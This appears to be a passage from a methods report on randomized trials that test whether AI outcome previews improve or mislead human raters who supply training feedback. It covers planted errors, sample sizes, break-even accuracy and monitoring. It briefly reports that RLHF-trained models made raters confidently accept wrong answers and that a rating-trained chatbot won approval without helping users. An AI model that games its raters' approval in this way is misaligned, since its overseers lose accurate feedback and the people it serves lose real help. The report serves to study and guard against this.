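The planted errors should be small and specific. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, starts from a verified reference and introduces one known error. In a preview, the developer might change 20 outages in 100 to 5 and leave every other figure alone. The developer should copy mistakes the forecaster has actually made, because invented ones may be easier to spot. Most of the third group's previews should stay correct, since raters who see an error on every screen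 may stop trusting the previews altogether.

Each rater should stay in one group. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes this parallel design from a crossover, where people go through the conditions in sequence, and from an interleaved design, which randomises each task. Those alternatives need fewer people because each person's results are compared across conditions. But a rater who has read fifty previews knows roughly how often outages happen, and will use that knowledge on the next case without a preview.

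Chance can still put the better raters in one group. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned pilot that addresses this by having 50 students write and lock a first review of a manuscript before the researchers assign them to AI feedback or human review. The researchers will split the students at each degree level equally between the two groups and log any use of outside AI. A preview trial needs such a log too, because raters without a preview may consult a chatbot.

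Before the first rating, the developer should write down the main measure, the number of raters, the reasons for excluding anyone and when the trial will stop. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends recording people's expertise and experience with AI before assigning them, since these probably affect the results most. Researchers sometimes depart from their plans. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment on people checking AI answers, the researchers changed the incentives between two waves of participants and used a "no assistance" group that they hadn't registered. They reported both changes, so readers can discount the results accordingly.

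### Decision-aid measures for raters

The main measure should be the share of final ratings that pick the truly better plan, reported separately for cases where the preview is right and cases where it is wrong. A single average can hide a large gain and a large loss that cancel out. For a similar reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 experiments, left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching to its answer.

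Four measures from the trials of decision aids can help explain the main result.

| In medicine | For raters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short quiz on the outcomes shown | "Which plan leads to more break-ins within 30 days?" |
| Perception of risk | The rater's estimate compared with the true frequency | The rater says 8 outages in 100, and the records show 20 |
| Match between choice and values | The rating compared with the company's stated priorities | The chosen plan has the lower total harm when a break-in counts as four outages |
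| Decision regret | Willingness to keep the rating after learning the real outcome | "Outages followed 20 in 100 of these updates. Would you still choose Plan A?" |

As with the medical tests, a perfect quiz score shows only that a rater absorbed the figures, not that the figures are correct. A low score is more informative because it suggests that a better layout might help.

Checking whether a rater's choice matches the company's priorities takes two calculations, one with the outcomes the rater expects and one with the actual outcomes. Suppose a rater expects 25 outages and 1 break-in per 100 updates under Plan A, and 3 of each under Plan B. If a break-in counts as four outages, the totals are 29 and 15, so choosing Plan B fits the company's priorities. But if Plan A actually causes only 5 outages, its total is 9 and it was the better plan. A rater who chose Plan B weighed the outcomes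 correctly but overestimated Plan A's outages.

The closest model for testing regret is the keep-or-return choice that Liang and colleagues gave buyers in their shopping experiment. People who didn't buy an item learned nothing more about it, so those who had wrongly turned down a good one had no reason to regret it. Raters should therefore see the results of both plans. They should see how often each result occurs rather than what happened in one update, or outcome bias will lead them to abandon good ratings after bad luck.

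### Why confidence and satisfaction aren't enough

People often feel sure of wrong answers, so asking raters whether a preview helped is an unreliable test, though it could save a developer a lot of money. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF. In the shopping experiment, customers' immediate ratings of a chatbot trained on such ratings had no significant correlation with how well the customers had done.

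People are also poor at noticing that an adviser is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the experiment where students didn't learn the correct answers, the chatbot that had been wrong all four times persuaded 89% of students on the fifth question, and the one that had been right all four times persuaded 90%. Asked afterwards, students thought the chatbot that was always wrong had made fewer errors than the one that was wrong half the time.

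Raters' satisfaction is still worth recording, because raters who hate a screen will skim it or quit. But satisfaction isn't evidence that their ratings improved.

### How many raters the trial needs

Suppose raters without a preview are right 69.3% of the time, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 73.3%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance (the trial's power) of detecting a real rise of this size. The number of independent ratings in each group is

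$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.408}{0.04^2} \approx 2{,}000$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power.

Ratings by the same person aren't independent, because a careful rater tends to be right more often than a careless one. If each rater gives *m* ratings with a correlation of ρ between them, the developer has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 36 ratings per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 35 × 0.05 = 2.75. Each group in the trial then needs about 5,500 ratings from about 150 raters.

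| Ratings per rater | Raters per group | Ratings per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 36 | 153 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 119 | 11,900 |

Longer sessions soon stop helping, because the trial needs at least about 100 people per group (2,000 × 0.05) however many ratings each person gives. With only 20 pairs of plans, the result could depend on which 20 the developer picked, so a few hundred would be safer.

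The two accuracies in this example come from the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Their paper also gives a second figure for unassisted raters, 67.3%. With that figure, the rise is 6 points and about 70 raters per group would be enough. A small mistake about the starting accuracy can halve or double the number of raters a trial needs. The developer should plan the trial to detect the smallest gain that would justify the cost of previews, rather than the gain it hopes for.

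Detecting a small gain takes a very large trial. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined human and AI answers and beat the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. They estimated that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting that difference, barely above the 5% chance of reporting a difference if there were none. Detecting a gain one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many ratings, or 200,000 per group here.

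Serious harm is easier to find. If a wrong preview lowers accuracy from 61.5% to 45%, about 140 independent ratings per group will usually be enough to detect the drop. A small pilot can therefore rule out a very misleading preview, but it can't show that a preview is safe.

### The accuracy at which a preview breaks even

A preview counts as right here if its figures favour the better plan. Let *G* be the percentage points that raters gain when the preview is right and *L* the points they lose when it is wrong. If the forecaster is right in a share *a* of cases, the average change is *aG* − (1 − *a*)*L*. This is zero at

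$$a^{*} = \frac{L}{G + L}$$

In the fact-checking study, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 86% when the AI was right and lowered it from 61.5% to about 45% when it was wrong. With a gain of 14.7 points and a loss of about 16.5, the AI must be right more than about 53% of the time (16.5/31.2) for showing its output to improve accuracy overall. A forecaster with the same effects would raise raters' accuracy by about 8.5 points if it were right 80% of the time, and lower it slightly if it were right 50% of the time.

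That threshold applies only if the alternative is no help. To do as well as showing the evidence alone, verdicts had to be right at least 74% of the time, as calculated earlier. The developer should compare a preview with the best other screen it could use, and allow for some errors being more serious than others. If the mistakes that a wrong preview causes are three times as serious as those that a right one prevents, *L* becomes 49.5 and the threshold rises from 53% to 77%.

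Some advisers are easily accurate enough for their advice to be worth showing. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked the legal requirements for rulings that courts make when a defendant doesn't respond. The AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who used it followed some of its mistakes, but they gained more from its correct advice. Xu and colleagues found a gain of 17.4 points when the AI was right and no significant change when it was wrong. If wrong advice did no harm, the advice would be worth showing at any accuracy. But that estimate came from only 122 questions, so the study could have missed a moderate loss.

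Results also vary by task. When Xu and colleagues instead split questions into smaller parts for people to answer, accuracy rose by 25 points on hard reading questions, didn't change on spotting deception, and fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. A preview that passes its trial on software updates would need another trial for a different task, such as financial advice.

If a preview doesn't work well enough, the developer can test a fix in the same way, with planted errors in both groups. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were wrong. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each case. The researchers derived the score and traffic light from three other AI models. This group reasoned significantly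 better. A confidence score didn't help the DeepMind raters in this way, perhaps because it came from the same AI that had made the mistake.

### Counting the time

The 1.5 minutes that decision aids added to consultations give a rough idea of how much time a preview might add. When patients used the aid beforehand, Stacey and colleagues found that the consultation was no longer than usual, though only five trials measured this. Those patients still spent time on the aid at home, whereas a developer has to pay raters for every minute they spend reading a preview.

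Suppose a preview adds 1.5 minutes to each rating and raises accuracy by 4 points. Over 1,000 ratings, it adds 25 hours and produces 40 more correct ratings, or about 38 minutes per extra correct rating. The alternative is to have three people rate every case and take the majority answer. If each is right 69.3% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 77.5% of the time, a gain of 8.2 points. At four minutes per rating, roughly the pace in the fact-checking study, the two additional raters add about 98 minutes per extra correct rating.

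The preview is the better use of rating time in this example, but it wouldn't be if it raised accuracy by less than about 1.5 points. The trial should therefore record how long each rating takes in every group. The trial itself would take 1,100 hours of rating time, with three groups of 5,500 ratings at four minutes per rating.

### Warning signs in use

A preview that passes can still go wrong later, when raters are judging cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet. To detect this, the developer can leave the preview off a random 5% of comparisons and mix in a few old cases with planted errors. It should keep those cases out of the training data and tell raters that such checks exist, although this may make them more careful.

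| Warning sign | How to measure it | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings follow the preview even when it is wrong | The share of planted errors that raters follow, compared with how often raters without a preview make the same choice | The cases are simply hard |
| Raters disagree less | How often all the raters of a case agree, with and without a preview | The preview is accurate, so more raters are right |
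| Approval rises while real outcomes don't improve | Approval rates in each training round, beside outages on test copies and in later records | Outcomes such as break-ins take weeks to appear |

With 200 planted errors a month, the share that raters follow has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A jump from 40% to 55% would be easy to detect, but a slow drift might take several months to confirm.

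Suggestions alone can reduce disagreement among raters, as they did in the annotation experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, so less disagreement doesn't show that a preview works. The developer can tell copying from accuracy by looking at cases where errors were planted in the preview. If raters agree more on those cases too, and agree on the wrong plan, they are copying the preview.

The gap between approval and outcomes is the most serious sign, because it means the model being trained is already learning the wrong thing. This happened with the shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and anyone who looked only at those ratings would have thought training was going well.

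One possible response is to show raters the right answers to the planted cases soon after they rate them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, when students got such feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it on the first question and 35% on the fourth. Without feedback, its success rate didn't change systematically. But even with feedback, it persuaded 61% on the last question, where students had been least sure of their own answers. The original trial should include feedback only if raters will get it in normal work, because it would otherwise make them look more sceptical than they will be.

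### When to test again

Every repeat of the trial needs a new group without a preview, because evidence stopped helping the fact-checkers once they had practised. Jain and colleagues reran their unassisted group for this reason. In a later run that was open to earlier participants, raters with evidence were right 75.1% of the time on the hard sentences, and practised raters without help were right 74.1% of the time. Comparing the 75.1% with the original unassisted group's 67.3% would have suggested a gain of about 8 points instead of 1.

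The trained model changes too, and the forecaster's errors can influence how. If the forecaster underestimates outages for one kind of script, plans with such scripts get better ratings, and training makes them more common. The forecaster's accuracy on current plans can then fall below the break-even point even though the forecaster itself hasn't changed. Reusing the cases from the first trial would miss this, so each repeat should include recent plans from the trained model, with outcomes from test runs or new records.

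A full trial after every training round would cost too much. The developer could run the small check for serious harm each round and repeat the full trial when a warning sign appears, when many raters are new or have become much more experienced, or when anyone changes the forecaster or the screen. While waiting for the new results, the developer can train the reward model on the ratings that raters locked before seeing the preview.
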